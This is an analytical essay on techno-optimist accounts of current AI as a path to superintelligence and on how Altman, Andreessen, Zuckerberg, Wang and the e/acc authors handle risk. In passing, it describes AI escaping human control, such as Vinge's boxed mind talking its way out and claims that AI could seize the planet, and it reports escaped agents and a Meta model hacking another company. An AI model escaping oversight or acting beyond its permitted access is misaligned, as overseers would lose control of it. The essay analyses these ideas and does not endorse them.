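# Techno-optimist accounts of today's AI as a path to superintelligence, and how they treat the risks

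## What is the view that today's AI leads to superintelligence, and who holds it?

Many of the people who build, fund and write about artificial intelligence think today's systems are an early step towards machines far more capable than any human. Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, wrote in *The Gentle Singularity* (2025), "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." He argued that the hardest scientific insights, the ones that produced systems like GPT-4, are behind us and will take the field a long way. He added that the resulting tools now help researchers build better tools, which he called "a larval version of recursive self-improvement", a process in which AI systems improve AI systems and each gain speeds the next.

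The stepping-stone view, as it may be called, is that today's AI is an early stage of development that leads to artificial general intelligence and then to superintelligence. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people across most cognitive tasks. Some definitions are loose. Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, require only that a system match or surpass human intelligence "across a range of different tasks". Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best human minds in nearly every field. The newspaper columnist Rafizadeh, in *What if superintelligence were to make the world a better place?*, takes a similar definition from the philosopher Nick Bostrom and stresses that faster calculation alone would not qualify.

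Techno-optimism is the separate belief that technological progress does, or with the right choices will, make the world much better on balance. A person can hold this belief without expecting superintelligence, or the reverse. Catastrophic risk is the chance of very large-scale harm. Existential risk is the part of it that would end humanity or permanently take away its control of its own future. Alignment, the technical problem at the centre of most arguments about existential risk, means getting an AI system to pursue what its makers or users intend. Altman goes further and wants systems to act towards what people collectively want over the long term. His example of failure is the social media feed, which is very good at keeping people scrolling but overrides their longer-term preferences to do so.

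The AI systems that are supposed to lead to superintelligence have been used on famous problems in mathematics. According to Rafizadeh, OpenAI reported in September 2026 that thousands of AI agents (systems that take a series of actions towards a goal with little human direction) had together produced a formal proof addressing the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven mathematics problems that each carry a million-dollar prize. In November, a mathematician at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. Others have since verified it, according to Williams's *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (2026).

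Yet the same technology remains inconsistent. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task it can complete at a given success rate, based on how long the task takes a skilled human. In May 2026 the best time horizon was about sixteen hours of software work, but the cognitive scientist Marcus pointed out in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that this was at a 50% success rate. At 80%, the horizon is much shorter. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, examined data from inside OpenAI and Google in November and found that AI handles far shorter tasks in messy real work than the benchmarks suggest. A model's success on a very hard problem is therefore a poor guide to whether it will get the next, easier job right.

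Most people who see today's AI as a stepping stone to superintelligence know that it has limits. The podcaster Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, expects superintelligence by 2030, but he has also argued for a year and a half that present models lack basic learning abilities and are less productive as a result. Progress toward self-improvement is also mixed. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic and concluded that the company now improves its models on well-defined tasks at nearly twice its earlier pace, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed roughly 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, with a lot of uncertainty. It also found that Anthropic's researchers used the models mainly as assistants. Outsiders have to take much of this on trust, because Anthropic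 removed most of the evidence that METR thought most useful from the public version.

### Where the idea comes from

Fisher and Severini trace this kind of extrapolation to the historian Henry Adams. In 1904 Adams generalised the doubling rate of coal extraction into a "Law of Acceleration", which he later extended to human thought. He expected progress to look like "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest.

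The version that concerns machines comes from the British mathematician I. J. Good (1966), who defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one, which could do the same, and an "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. Good concluded that the first such machine would be the last invention people ever need make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". He thought it more likely than not that somebody would build one before 2000.

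Vernor Vinge, a computer scientist and science fiction writer, gave the event its current name, the Singularity. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) said he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He listed four routes to it: computers that "wake up", large networks that do, very close links between people and machines, and biological improvement of the human brain. He thought nobody could stop the Singularity, because every advance in automation brings such a military and economic advantage that a ban would only give the lead to someone else. He also doubted that Good's condition could be met, arguing that a mind confined by keepers who think a million times more slowly would eventually talk its way out. Although he professed "rampant technological optimism", Vinge named human extinction as one possible outcome and suspected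 it might not be the worst.

The inventor Ray Kurzweil popularised the idea. His 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*, as Fortune (2026) summarises it, predicted human-level AI by around 2029 and a merger of people and computers by around 2045. He bases these predictions on a law of accelerating returns, under which each technology's progress levels off but its successor improves faster. Good's date has passed, but Vinge's range has not ended and Kurzweil's first date is still ahead. Vinge gave a range because, as he reported, a colleague had mocked enthusiasts for having already made such claims for thirty years.

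Superintelligence was a fringe concern in 1993 and is now part of the working agenda of large laboratories. In *What comes after AGI?*, an essay for Google DeepMind's institute, Genewein (2026) describes four pathways from AGI to superintelligence: bigger models with more data, new technical paradigms, better coordination among agents, and recursive self-improvement. The first directly continues what the laboratories do now, though the second might not.

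### Transformationalists and sceptics

Fisher and Severini, two political scientists at Georgetown University, offer the most useful classification of views on AGI. They ask whether people expect AGI to transform society, and set aside whether it would be good or bad. They say the question of transformation comes first logically and that public debate tends to skip it. They call people who expect transformation transformationalists and those who doubt it sceptics. Each camp has a strong and a weak form.

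Strong transformationalists hold that the transformation is inevitable. Vinge and Kurzweil are in this group, and Fisher and Severini also include Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, and Altman, citing a 2021 essay in which he calls the coming change "unstoppable". Weak transformationalists claim only that the transformation is likely. Fisher and Severini's example is Bostrom, who says the outcome depends on present trends continuing and on superintelligence being technically possible. He thinks both conditions will probably hold but that neither is guaranteed.

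Weak sceptics accept that one can forecast technology over the long run, but they expect progress to follow a different curve. Theodore Modis, whose data Kurzweil used, argues that anything under competitive pressure follows an S-curve, which rises steeply and then flattens, and that Kurzweil has mistaken the middle of the S for endless growth. Modis's own record shows how hard it is to predict when the curve will flatten. In 2005 he fitted an S-curve to internet use and expected it to settle at about 72%, but in the United States it has since passed 90%. Strong sceptics think such long-range forecasts are not worth making, or rule out non-biological intelligence on philosophical grounds, as John Searle did. The economist Daron Acemoglu leans towards strong scepticism and deliberately limits his estimates of AI's effects to ten years.

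*Making AI Inevitable* argues that these camps differ more over history and philosophy than over engineering. They disagree about whether intelligence is possible outside biology, how far ahead anyone can sensibly predict, and whether innovation accelerates, continues steadily, or stalls. Fisher and Severini doubt that even the cautious transformationalists escape the older, more prophetic tradition. Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* relied on surveys of experts, and about 68% of the people surveyed came from conferences the pollsters had run.

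That objection is fair against the surveys of 2014. It has less force against the current case, which rests largely on measured trends. Williams cites the time horizon, which has doubled roughly every seven months since 2019 and every three to four months since 2024. Data can therefore now help with part of the dispute. But no measurement taken in 2026 can show how long a trend will last, and the philosophical disagreement about that is as unresolved as it was in January 2025.

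The stepping-stone view is also narrower than transformationalism, since a transformationalist could believe that AGI will remake the world but that the present kind of AI is a dead end. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the forecasting field, separates "scaling maximalists" from "paradigm shift advocates". Scaling maximalists expect more of the same methods, with AI helping in the research, to produce AGI as soon as the late 2020s or early 2030s. Paradigm shift advocates think deep learning is a sound foundation but insufficient on its own.

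### Two questions, four positions

It helps to ask anyone who speaks about AI and the future whether present AI leads to superintelligence, and whether superintelligence would be very dangerous.

Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI who joined its board in September 2026, answers yes to both questions. He shares the fear of a rapid cycle of self-improvement, and Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) quotes him as expecting that without more robust alignment people would "permanently lose control" of a superintelligence, after which most of them could die. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote the 2025 book arguing that superhuman AI would kill everyone, have not softened their position. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, an anniversary post named after the book, Yudkowsky, So8res (Soares's username) and Sabien (2026) review a year of advances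 and escaped agents and ask for help in the fight. The economics writer Noah Smith goes further than all of them on the first question. In *Superintelligence is already here, today*, on his blog Noahpinion, he calls AI's abilities "jagged", better than ours in some areas and worse in others, but argues that human intelligence is jagged too. He bets that today's AI could already take control of the planet if it had lasting autonomy and memory, capable robots and a fully automated supply chain.

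Prakash Narayanan, a techno-optimist who posts about AI, takes the opposite view of the danger. He once identified with effective accelerationism (e/acc), a movement that wants the fastest possible technological progress, but has since left it. In a November 2026 debate, which his opponent Shapira wrote up in *There’s ZERO Chance of AI Doom By 2050*, Narayanan says he expects recursive self-improvement within a year. He also puts his p(doom), insiders' shorthand for the odds of AI destroying humanity (Axios, *Here's how AI could kill us all*, 2026), at "literally zero" up to 2050. Yet he allows a 5% chance that silicon will have replaced every human body by then, which he evidently does not count as doom.

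Others reject both the forecast of superintelligence and the warnings of catastrophe. A July 2026 essay in the online magazine Persuasion, *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence*, denies that AI is nearing a runaway transition or that the result would threaten humanity, though it grants that AI can do harm and needs regulation. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, has long opposed the extinction argument. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, he holds that language models cannot reach human-level intelligence because they lack a model of the world, sensory contact with it, and the capacity to plan. Williams counts the psychologist Steven Pinker, another critic of AI doom, among the "responsible" sceptics, who accept that AI is advancing fast but doubt that it will bring superintelligence and upheaval within a few years.

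| | Superintelligence would be very dangerous | It would not |
|---|---|---|
| **Present AI leads to superintelligence** | Paul Christiano; Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares; Noah Smith | Prakash Narayanan |
| **Present AI does not, or not soon** | Anyone who expects superintelligence only from a new paradigm, and fears it | Yann LeCun (on language models); Steven Pinker; the *Persuasion* essay |

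Lists of people who dismiss AI risk often wrongly group LeCun and Pinker with investors and executives who promise superintelligence. LeCun and Pinker do not hold the stepping-stone view, so nobody can accuse them of promising superintelligence while dismissing its dangers. That makes the lower left cell a coherent position, but it has a weakness. LeCun's case is against language models, so the question of danger would return if some other design supplied what he finds missing in them.

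Altman and Kurzweil fit neither of the table's upper cells well, because both expect superintelligence and treat the danger as real but manageable. The blogger thezvi, in *The Three AI Pills*, thinks that sincere disagreements about AI are usually about what future systems will be able to do. That seems right for the difference between the table's two rows, but it does not explain the gap between Christiano and Narayanan, who both expect self-improving AI soon.

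### Dismissal and rebuttal

Writers can reject a risk with a rebuttal or a dismissal. A rebuttal gives reasons against a premise of the argument that the risk is real. A dismissal sets the risk aside without answering that argument, by leaving it out, putting it off, giving it a belittling name or attacking the motives of those who raise it.

Narayanan gives an argument for his probability of zero. He says that AI is a multiplayer game in which somebody has to pay for every data centre, so the market will keep any one system from dominating the future. This may well be wrong. It barely addresses the possibility that many systems together push people aside, and it would have to be extraordinarily strong to justify a probability of zero. But he identifies a premise he disputes, that one AI could outrun all the others, and gives a reason to doubt it that opponents can answer.

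One example of a dismissal is a 2023 remark by the investor Marc Andreessen, quoted by Fisher and Severini. He wrote that people who fear AI are either "naive ideologues" or "self-interested opportunists", the second group being chief executives who want regulation to shut out competitors. Even if this were true of all of them, it would not change the chance of losing control of a superintelligence. The label "dismissal" applies only to this passage, since a writer can dismiss an argument in one place and rebut it in another.

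Some people who are not techno-optimists also dismiss fears about AI. In *Hyster-AI*, for example, the journalist Higgins (2026) defines "doomers" as people whose worry about AI has gone "past the point of rational fear". Anyone who accepts that definition accepts that doomers' worry is irrational before considering their arguments.

Optimists can still take the risks seriously. Altman's cheerful essay puts solving alignment first in its list of things to do, ahead of spreading superintelligence widely, and in September 2026 he told Axios that "we are just sailing in unknown waters". According to MIT SHASS's *Ray Kurzweil ’70 reinforces his optimism in tech progress* (2025), Kurzweil said in a 2025 lecture that the threats of AI are real and must be taken seriously, but that "we are not doomed to fail" at controlling them. Rafizadeh grants that worries about loss of control are serious, but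 suggests that very high intelligence might tend towards kindness, because the cleverest people he meets are often among the kindest. This is a weak reason, because those people share a human upbringing and human instincts, and Rafizadeh himself points out that an AI need not inherit either.

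## What do the best-known optimist statements say about risk?

The best-known optimist texts of the past four years range from manifestos built on physics to letters from chief executives, and their writers treat risk in quite different ways. A writer who does not simply accept a risk can leave it out (omission), admit it but leave the answer for later (deferral), describe it as something else, such as a superstition or a political problem (relabelling), or say that it is not real (denial, or rebuttal if the writer gives reasons). Most of the writers combine two or more of these.

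### The accelerationist notes of 2022

In *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, Beff Jezos and bayeslord (2022) set out the thinking behind effective accelerationism (e/acc) as a list of short points. Both names are pseudonyms. Jezos is Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who had worked on quantum computing at Google. They start from the physicist Jeremy England's theory that matter tends to arrange itself to capture more energy from its surroundings and turn it into entropy. They treat evolution as a special case of this, and intelligence as a faster version of the same process. They describe companies and states as "meta-organisms" that compete for resources, and capitalism, which moves resources to the useful ones, as a form of intelligence. They believe the process leads towards a "technocapital singularity", and they want to get there sooner.

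Jezos and bayeslord promise a civilisation that spreads beyond the solar system and uses far more energy. To connect the present to that future, they rely on scale and a general tendency they find in physics. They do not discuss any AI system that existed in 2022. They suppose that even consciousness appears once an intelligence is large and well optimised enough.

Near the end, Jezos and bayeslord answer people they call "AGI alarmists". One fear is that AI might replace people with "zombies", minds that are intelligent but feel nothing. They deny this risk on the grounds that such minds would lose out to conscious ones, but they offer no evidence that consciousness helps a system compete. They do not deny that machines may replace humans. They profess "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate", and they compare the wish to keep intelligence in human form with the old belief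 that the sun goes round the earth. They add that if every species had feared its own successors, humans would never have evolved. This clearly relabels what others call extinction as a step in evolution. Defenders of the movement reply that Jezos does not want AI to kill everyone, since he thinks a world with less consciousness is worth less. That is true, but a world full of conscious machines and empty of people would satisfy that standard.

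Their case for markets over regulation uses Fisher's fundamental theorem of natural selection. In their version, the average fitness of a population rises at a rate proportional to the variance in fitness among its members:

dw̄/dt ∝ Var(w)

Here w is the fitness of a member and w̄ is the average. Regulation reduces variance, so on this argument it slows adaptation. But the theorem concerns average fitness, which rises because less fit members leave fewer descendants, and those members could be human. The theorem may support the claim that competition produces more capable systems, but it does not show that people will fare well among them.

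In a comment under the notes, a reader made a related objection by imagining a doctor who declines to treat a woman's cancer because the "will of the universe" is that her nutrients should feed younger organisms. Even if physics favours some outcome, that is no reason to want it. E/acc writings are also in tension over whether people have any choice. In *E/acc rising*, Santiago Cortés quotes another e/acc manifesto's claim that the engine of technocapitalism "cannot be stopped". Yet Jezos and bayeslord urge people to speed the process up and warn them against slowing it down, which makes sense only if people can affect its pace.

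### Andreessen in 2023

Marc Andreessen reached a much larger audience with "Why AI Will Save the World", an essay published in June 2023 by his venture capital firm, a16z. He describes AI as a possible way "to make everything we care about better". He cites findings that more intelligent people do better on almost every measure, from income and health to the ability to resolve conflicts, and he credits intelligence with raising living standards roughly 10,000-fold over 4,000 years. Because AI augments human intelligence, he argues, it should improve all of these outcomes further. He says this has already begun with systems like ChatGPT and will speed up "if we let it".

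The evidence in the first step compares people with one another. It applies to AI only if AI adds to its users' abilities and stays under their direction, which people who fear a loss of control dispute. Andreessen mostly writes about AI as an aid to human minds, but he also imagines machines that replace all existing human labour, and he expects this to start an upward spiral to "a material utopia".

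He then takes up five risks: that AI will kill everyone, ruin society, take people's jobs, cause crippling inequality, or help bad people do bad things. He rejects the first four and accepts the fifth. On jobs, he argues that cheaper goods leave people with money to spend on new ones, which creates new work. On inequality, he argues that the owner of a technology gets richest by selling it to everyone. On misuse, he answers that nearly every harmful use is already a crime and that defenders can use AI too. Criminal law is a weak answer to the worst cases, since punishing somebody after a bioweapon attack helps none of its victims, so his answer there depends mainly on defence. He adds a sixth risk, that China will dominate AI instead of the West, and calls it the greatest.

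Andreessen gives two reasons for dismissing fears of extinction. He argues that AI has no aims of its own because it is not alive, an argument that needs separate treatment. He also complains that people who fear AI offer no testable hypothesis and cannot say how anyone would know that danger was near. His demand for a testable hypothesis and warning signs was fair in 2023, and experiments can meet it.

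But about half of the passage on extinction concerns the people who believe in the risk. Andreessen suggests that some exaggerate the danger to make their own work seem more important, that others are "paid to be doomers", and that the rest belong to a cult. He matches this cult line by line to an encyclopedia's description of movements that await the end of the world. Shortly before this, he writes that impugning people's motives is not sufficient, but he makes an exception here because some of them advocate violence, such as air strikes on data centres. The cult comparison would apply equally well to a group whose prediction was correct.

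Andreessen also uses "AI alignment" to mean the project of people who worry about hate speech and misinformation, and he urges readers not to let "the thought police suppress AI". Some people did use the term this way, but its older and more common meaning is technical, and a reader who knew only his essay would think alignment meant censorship.

In October 2023 Andreessen followed the essay with "The Techno-Optimist Manifesto", in which he describes more directly where AI is going. "We are literally making sand think", he writes in a passage that 404 Media quotes. According to the Genetic Literacy Project, he defends accelerationism as a way to fulfil Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns. He claims that markets and innovation form a "techno-capital machine" that spirals upward without end, though Fortune (2023) remarked that he doesn't mention centuries of market crashes. He promises a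 population of 50 billion before people settle other planets, and TechSpot's *Marc Andreessen publishes manifesto* lists car crashes, pandemics and friendly fire among the causes of death he thinks AI could fix.

Marc Andreessen's manifesto treats danger mainly as a story people tell. He replies that people "will always be the masters of technology" (Hagy, 2023, *Marc Andreessen's 'Techno-Optimist Manifesto'*). He bases this on history, but no technology in that history could plan. He also says that slowing AI would lead to deaths, which he calls a form of murder. A column in Fortune (2023) asked about "the lives that AI could just as theoretically end". The columnist also accused him of inventing opponents who are against technology itself, but granted that a few people, such as Signal's president Meredith Whittaker, see no positive use for generative AI.

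### Altman's two-step plan

*The Gentle Singularity* is harder to classify. Altman expects intelligence and energy to become "wildly abundant" in the 2030s, and he thinks that with good governance people could then in theory have anything else. He forecast that systems that can produce novel insights would probably arrive in 2026, and this autumn's mathematical proofs bear that out. He also forecast that robots might do real-world tasks in 2027. He describes three self-reinforcing loops: AI helps with AI research, the money AI earns pays for more data centres, and robots could eventually run the mines, lorries and factories that make more robots and chips. The cost of intelligence would then fall to near the cost of electricity.

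Altman names risks at three points. Early on he notes that hundreds of millions of people rely on ChatGPT, so "a small misalignment" could do a great deal of harm. Later he expects "whole classes of jobs" to disappear, but also expects the world to grow rich enough to try new policies. Near the end he proposes solving alignment first, and then making superintelligence cheap, widely available and not too concentrated in any person, company or country. He wants a robust guarantee of alignment, but he doesn't say how to achieve it, how hard that would be, or what should happen if superintelligence arrives first.

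In *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz goes through Altman's essay passage by passage. He thanks Altman for publishing it and says it contains much that is good, but objects that its reassurances set a very low bar. Altman writes that the 2030s may not be wildly different in the most important ways, because people will still love their families and swim in lakes. Mowshowitz replies that people did those things in 1000 BCE too, so Altman is claiming little more than that people will be alive. Altman also finds the present less weird than one might expect so close to superintelligence. Mowshowitz answers that building superintelligence would change the world much more than being close to building it does.

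Mowshowitz is harder on Altman's idea that people can adapt to almost anything. He argues that people can't adapt to changes that kill them or take away what they need to live. When machines displaced workers in the past, the workers moved to tasks that machines could not do, but if AI is better at everything, it will do the new tasks as well. Altman also expects people and machines to merge slowly. Mowshowitz responds with the example of chess, where, after programs overtook human players, a human and a program together could still beat a program alone for a brief period, until the human no longer added anything.

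Mowshowitz mainly criticizes Altman's plan. He asks how users can have a lot of freedom if every AI system acts on what people collectively want, and who decides what that is. Altman partly answers this by saying that society should set "broad bounds" within which users are free. But he leaves those bounds to a conversation that he hopes the world will start soon, and Mowshowitz accuses him of avoiding that conversation himself. Mowshowitz also doubts that society would remain resilient once AI systems were its most capable members. Above all, he complains that Altman makes solving alignment the first step but never addresses the technical side of it.

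Mowshowitz reproduces an exchange in which two people who work on AI risk disagree about whether Altman describes the problem correctly. Eli Lifland says he worries most that nobody will be able to align a superintelligence with any goal, whereas Altman's example of the social media feed suggests a system that serves short-term goals instead of long-term ones. Jeffrey Ladish answers that aligning a system to a long-term goal already includes being able to align it to some goal. He thinks Altman is "wildly optimistic" but has the right target. Ladish is right about the logic, but Lifland's point is that the example makes the problem look milder than it is. Mowshowitz supports Lifland indirectly by observing that the feeds do serve the companies that run them. Those companies know how to serve users better and choose not to, but the makers of a superintelligence might not know how to make it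 serve anyone.

Several points still count in Altman's favor. The essay is only about 1,700 words long and is written for a general audience, and OpenAI publishes its technical safety work elsewhere, so the lack of a method in the essay is no evidence that the company has none. Altman also relies on society to learn from its mistakes only in the second step of his plan, after the first has succeeded. Mowshowitz himself defends Altman's silence about policy, arguing that any serious proposal would trade off things people hold sacred, and that naming the trade-offs before they become unavoidable would only invite attack.

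The brevity of Altman's piece is a better excuse for the missing method than for the tone. He had room for a sentence admitting that nobody yet knew how to give such a guarantee. Instead he closes with the hope that humanity will scale "smoothly, exponentially and uneventfully through superintelligence". Mowshowitz reads this wish as a request not to regulate Altman.

### Zuckerberg and Andreessen, 2025 to 2026

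Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, published a much shorter letter, *Personal Superintelligence*, in July 2025. He promises everyone an AI that knows them deeply and helps them reach their goals, have adventures and be better friends. He links this to present systems in three sentences. He says that Meta has begun to see "glimpses" of its AI systems improving themselves, that the improvement is slow but undeniable, and that superintelligence is therefore in sight. He gives no measurement of the improvement, and slow self-improvement need not lead to superintelligence if it runs into limits.

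Zuckerberg writes that superintelligence will raise "novel safety concerns", which he does not specify, and that Meta will have to be careful about what it releases openly. The only danger he describes is that superintelligence could become "a force focused on replacing large swaths of society", which he attributes to other companies' plans. TechRepublic's *Mark Zuckerberg* read the brief remark on safety as a sign of self-interest. It at least indicates his priorities, since he wrote more about the smart glasses that Meta sells.

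By May 2026 Andreessen thought AI had passed the first milestone. He said on Joe Rogan's podcast that it had reached AGI about three months earlier, meaning that it was now "as smart as a person". TechRadar's *We crossed that about 3 months ago* reports that he named GPT-5.5, Claude 4.6 and Gemini 3.0. He relied largely on his own experience, saying that 99% of the time AI gave him a better answer than almost any expert he could reach. ForkLog's *Bots Manage Bots* points out that he cited no scientific definition or consensus. Good answers to an investor's questions are some evidence of breadth, but they don't show whether a system can carry out a long piece of work unattended. Andreessen went on to discuss robots, which he expects AGI to control.

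TechRadar reports that he discussed two dangers, job losses and overwork, and again rejected the first. He thinks some people have become so productive with AI that they sleep less, which he calls the "AI vampire". He may have discussed other dangers, since the article is only a summary of a three-hour conversation. A month earlier he had been more moderate about the speed of change. According to a16z's *Marc Andreessen on AI Winters and Agent Breakthroughs* (2026), he argued that utopians and doomers both expect change to come too fast, because a world of eight billion people is messy. His firm's notes on the Rogan episode, *Marc Andreessen on AI, California, and the Future of America* (Andreessen and Rogan, 2026), still present AI more as "cognitive augmentation" than as replacement.

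Zuckerberg returned to the subject in August 2026 with a letter ten times as long as his first. Chan and Ortutay (2026) note in *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk* that it appeared days after a Meta model had hacked another company. The letter, Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, covers concerns from jobs to bioterrorism and control of superintelligence. He thinks the usual approach to alignment is "fundamentally flawed" because people hold opposed values, so no single superintelligence could be benevolent to all of them. He would give everyone a superintelligence and let people check one another, as they do in a democracy. He argues that the courts would be unfair if only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, but fairer than they are today if everyone had one.

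This is a serious argument against giving a single system control over the future, however well meant. PPC Land, a marketing trade publication, points out that Zuckerberg compares one owner with universal access but leaves out the case in between, where everyone has some access and a few have far more. The argument also does not address Lifland's worry. People can check one another through their AI systems only if the systems do what their owners want.

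In a passage that PPC Land quotes, Zuckerberg argues that billions of people will adopt personal agents only if those agents share their goals. Once billions are using and scrutinising the agents, he says, "we will have solved alignment to individuals' interests". Altman's example of social media feeds counts against this. Billions of people use such feeds, including Meta's, but Altman considers them misaligned with what users want in the long run. Wide use shows that people find a product attractive, but an AI system could be attractive and still serve them badly.

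Zuckerberg is more cautious about biological weapons. He calls for "additional humility" because history offers few precedents, and would adjust Meta's strategy if harmful examples began to emerge. PPC Land notes that he sets no threshold for doing so. Waiting for examples works when the first ones are small, but nobody can guarantee that with a pathogen. Some of his proposals are concrete. He wants laboratories to give the government unfinished versions of new models to review, and according to Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026), Meta's independent board will have the power to approve the safety criteria for releases and check that each release meets them. He told Axios that centralisation worried him more than any of the specific risks others talk about.

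### How much room the dangers get

The estimates below show that the share of a text devoted to risk is a poor guide to how seriously its writer takes risk.

| Text | Room for risk | Main treatment | In the writer's words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jezos and bayeslord, 2022 | Seven of some three dozen points | Relabelling, with some denial | "evolutionary forks" |
| Andreessen's essay for a16z, June 2023 | Most of the text; about a sixth on extinction | Denial, with relabelling | "a profound category error" |
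| Andreessen's manifesto, October 2023 | None of its fifteen parts has AI's dangers as its subject | Omission | "Any deceleration of AI will cost lives" |
| Altman, June 2025 | About an eighth; some 70 words on alignment | Deferral | "Solve the alignment problem" |
| Zuckerberg's first letter for Meta, July 2025 | Two sentences on safety, about 4% | Deferral | "We'll need to be rigorous" |
| Zuckerberg's second letter for Meta, August 2026 | About half | Relabelling, with reasons | "It is about the balance of power" |

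Andreessen spends almost all of his 2023 essay on risk and rejects most of the risks he discusses. Altman writes far less about risk but accepts the central danger. It is hard to rank the two on a single scale of optimism, because Altman thinks there is a problem to solve first and Andreessen doesn't think there is one.

A promise to address risks later is also harder to judge than a denial of them. Readers can check Andreessen's reasons against experiments, but they can't test a promise to be rigorous later until they see what the company does. Zuckerberg did follow up. He didn't name the dangers in his 2025 letter, but a year later he named them and proposed measures against several. However, he mostly recast the problem of controlling a superintelligence as a question of who owns one.

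### Wang and the default path

Alexandr Wang, who co-founded the data-labelling company Scale AI and now leads Meta Superintelligence Labs, wrote on 22 November 2026 that superintelligence "is arriving" and that what people do over the next year will have great consequences.

Wang explains how present systems could lead to superintelligence more explicitly than Zuckerberg does. He starts in December 2024, when OpenAI's o3 model began to solve the hardest problems in the AIME, a mathematics competition for high school students. Raj (2026) reports in *Superintelligence is arriving* that Wang thinks those problems demand more raw ability than most engineers or business people need at work. He inferred that if AI still could not do their jobs, it must lack something else, such as context or specialist knowledge. Two years of work on those gaps made models good at coding, hacking and acting as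 agents. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis then convinced him that intelligence is no longer the limit in any field. He thinks AI research is much less demanding than that proof, so AI will soon automate it and improve itself.

Wang's argument is weak where it assumes that the harder a task is for people, the harder it is for machines. A proof is unusual because a computer can check it, and what Wang calls "plumbing" and experimentation may take far longer than he expects. But his conclusion about danger does not depend on his predicted dates.

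That conclusion is blunt for an executive in Wang's position. In the post, which TheWrap's *Meta AI Chief Warns Against Handing Over Society to Artificial Superintelligence* quotes at length, he finds it "hard to imagine" that humanity could control either self-improvement without constraints or a superintelligence a thousand times more capable than people. He criticises the industry's "lazy" habit of treating superintelligence as inevitable and safety as the only open problem. He argues that people should refuse a "handover" of society to AI, and that the industry will probably have to act quite differently from its "default path". In a second post, which ETV Bharat's *Superintelligence Is Near, Warns Meta's Alexandr Wang* (2026) reproduces, he says that "this path is not inevitable". That view sets him apart from the strong transformationalists, who think nobody can change course, and it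 makes every laboratory that stays on the path responsible for doing so.

Wang does not describe the alternative. The Free Press Journal's *Humanity Should Not Surrender Control To AI* points out that he does not say whether Meta itself is on the default path. Will Fithian, a Berkeley statistician quoted in Common Dreams, agreed with the post's main point but noted that Wang did not propose that Meta slow down or that the government force it to. Fithian himself proposes that companies stop training new frontier models and that the US negotiate with China to make the halt international.

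In his second post, Wang pointed to three actions. Meta had delayed its Muse model for months. It had also signed the SI Accords, a voluntary safety agreement that its main competitors signed too. Zuckerberg had called on every laboratory, including Meta, to spend the "vast majority" of its computing power on serving customers rather than on recursive self-improvement. Only Zuckerberg's proposal directly addresses the danger Wang describes. It would slow self-improvement if laboratories followed it, but a small share of a very large and growing amount of computing power could still be enough to run the process he fears.

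## How do optimists argue from unreliable systems to general intelligence?

Optimists seldom set the argument out step by step, but most versions of it depend on four premises:

1. The mistakes of present AI systems are a matter of degree. The systems can already do the right kinds of work, but not consistently enough or for long enough.
2. Mistakes become rarer as developers build larger systems and train them better.
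3. This improvement will continue until the systems are at least as dependable as people.
4. No ability that AGI needs lies off the trend.

If all four are true, present AI leads to AGI. The argument for superintelligence also requires that improvement not stop at the human level. Altman comes close to asserting all of this. He describes progress as "one smooth curve" that looks vertical ahead and flat behind, and he thinks "most of the path in front of us is now lit".

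The premises can fail separately. For example, AI systems might keep making fewer mistakes at programming but never learn to choose a good research question. The trend would be real, but it would not lead to AGI.

### Early cars and rockets

A familiar defence of unreliable AI compares it with older technologies that began badly. In The Dossier's *The Techno-Optimists Are Right*, an entrepreneur describes dismissing AI as a fad, like the metaverse and NFTs, then reconsidering when it cut hours of research to minutes. Critics point to "slop", the low-quality text and images that AI produces in bulk. The entrepreneur answers that judging AI by its slop is like judging the automobile by the first car accidents, or SpaceX by its early rocket failures.

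This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that bad early results show a technology to be worthless, but a much weaker argument for AGI. Early cars already did what later cars do, only worse. The first premise asserts that the same is true of AI, which is the point in dispute. The comparison also uses only technologies that succeeded, and many failed products had poor early versions too, so a poor early version is little help in predicting whether AI will succeed. The Dossier doesn't claim that AI will match people, and calls it a "force multiplier" for human intelligence, not a replacement. To get from that claim to AGI, an optimist needs evidence that the mistakes are shrinking, and some idea of how fast.

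### Scaling laws

A language model learns by predicting the next piece of a text, and its "loss" measures how badly it predicts on average. In 2020 researchers at OpenAI reported that loss falls in a regular way as developers add computing power, data and parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). For computing power C, the relation has this form:

L(C) = L∞ + a·C^(−α)

Here L∞ is the loss that would remain with any amount of computing power, because text is partly unpredictable. Developers find a and α by fitting the formula to small training runs. They can then estimate the loss of a much larger run before they pay for it.

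The exponent α tends to be small. If it is 0.05, for example, ten times the computing power removes only about 11% of the loss above the floor, and halving that loss takes about a million times as much computing power. Steady progress therefore requires spending to multiply repeatedly, unless better methods reduce the computing power needed.

A scaling law predicts average loss for one method of training on one kind of data, but not how low the loss must fall before a model can write a proof or finish a week-long project. A model could also predict text extremely well and still reproduce the errors in it. And the law may not hold beyond the range in which people have checked it.

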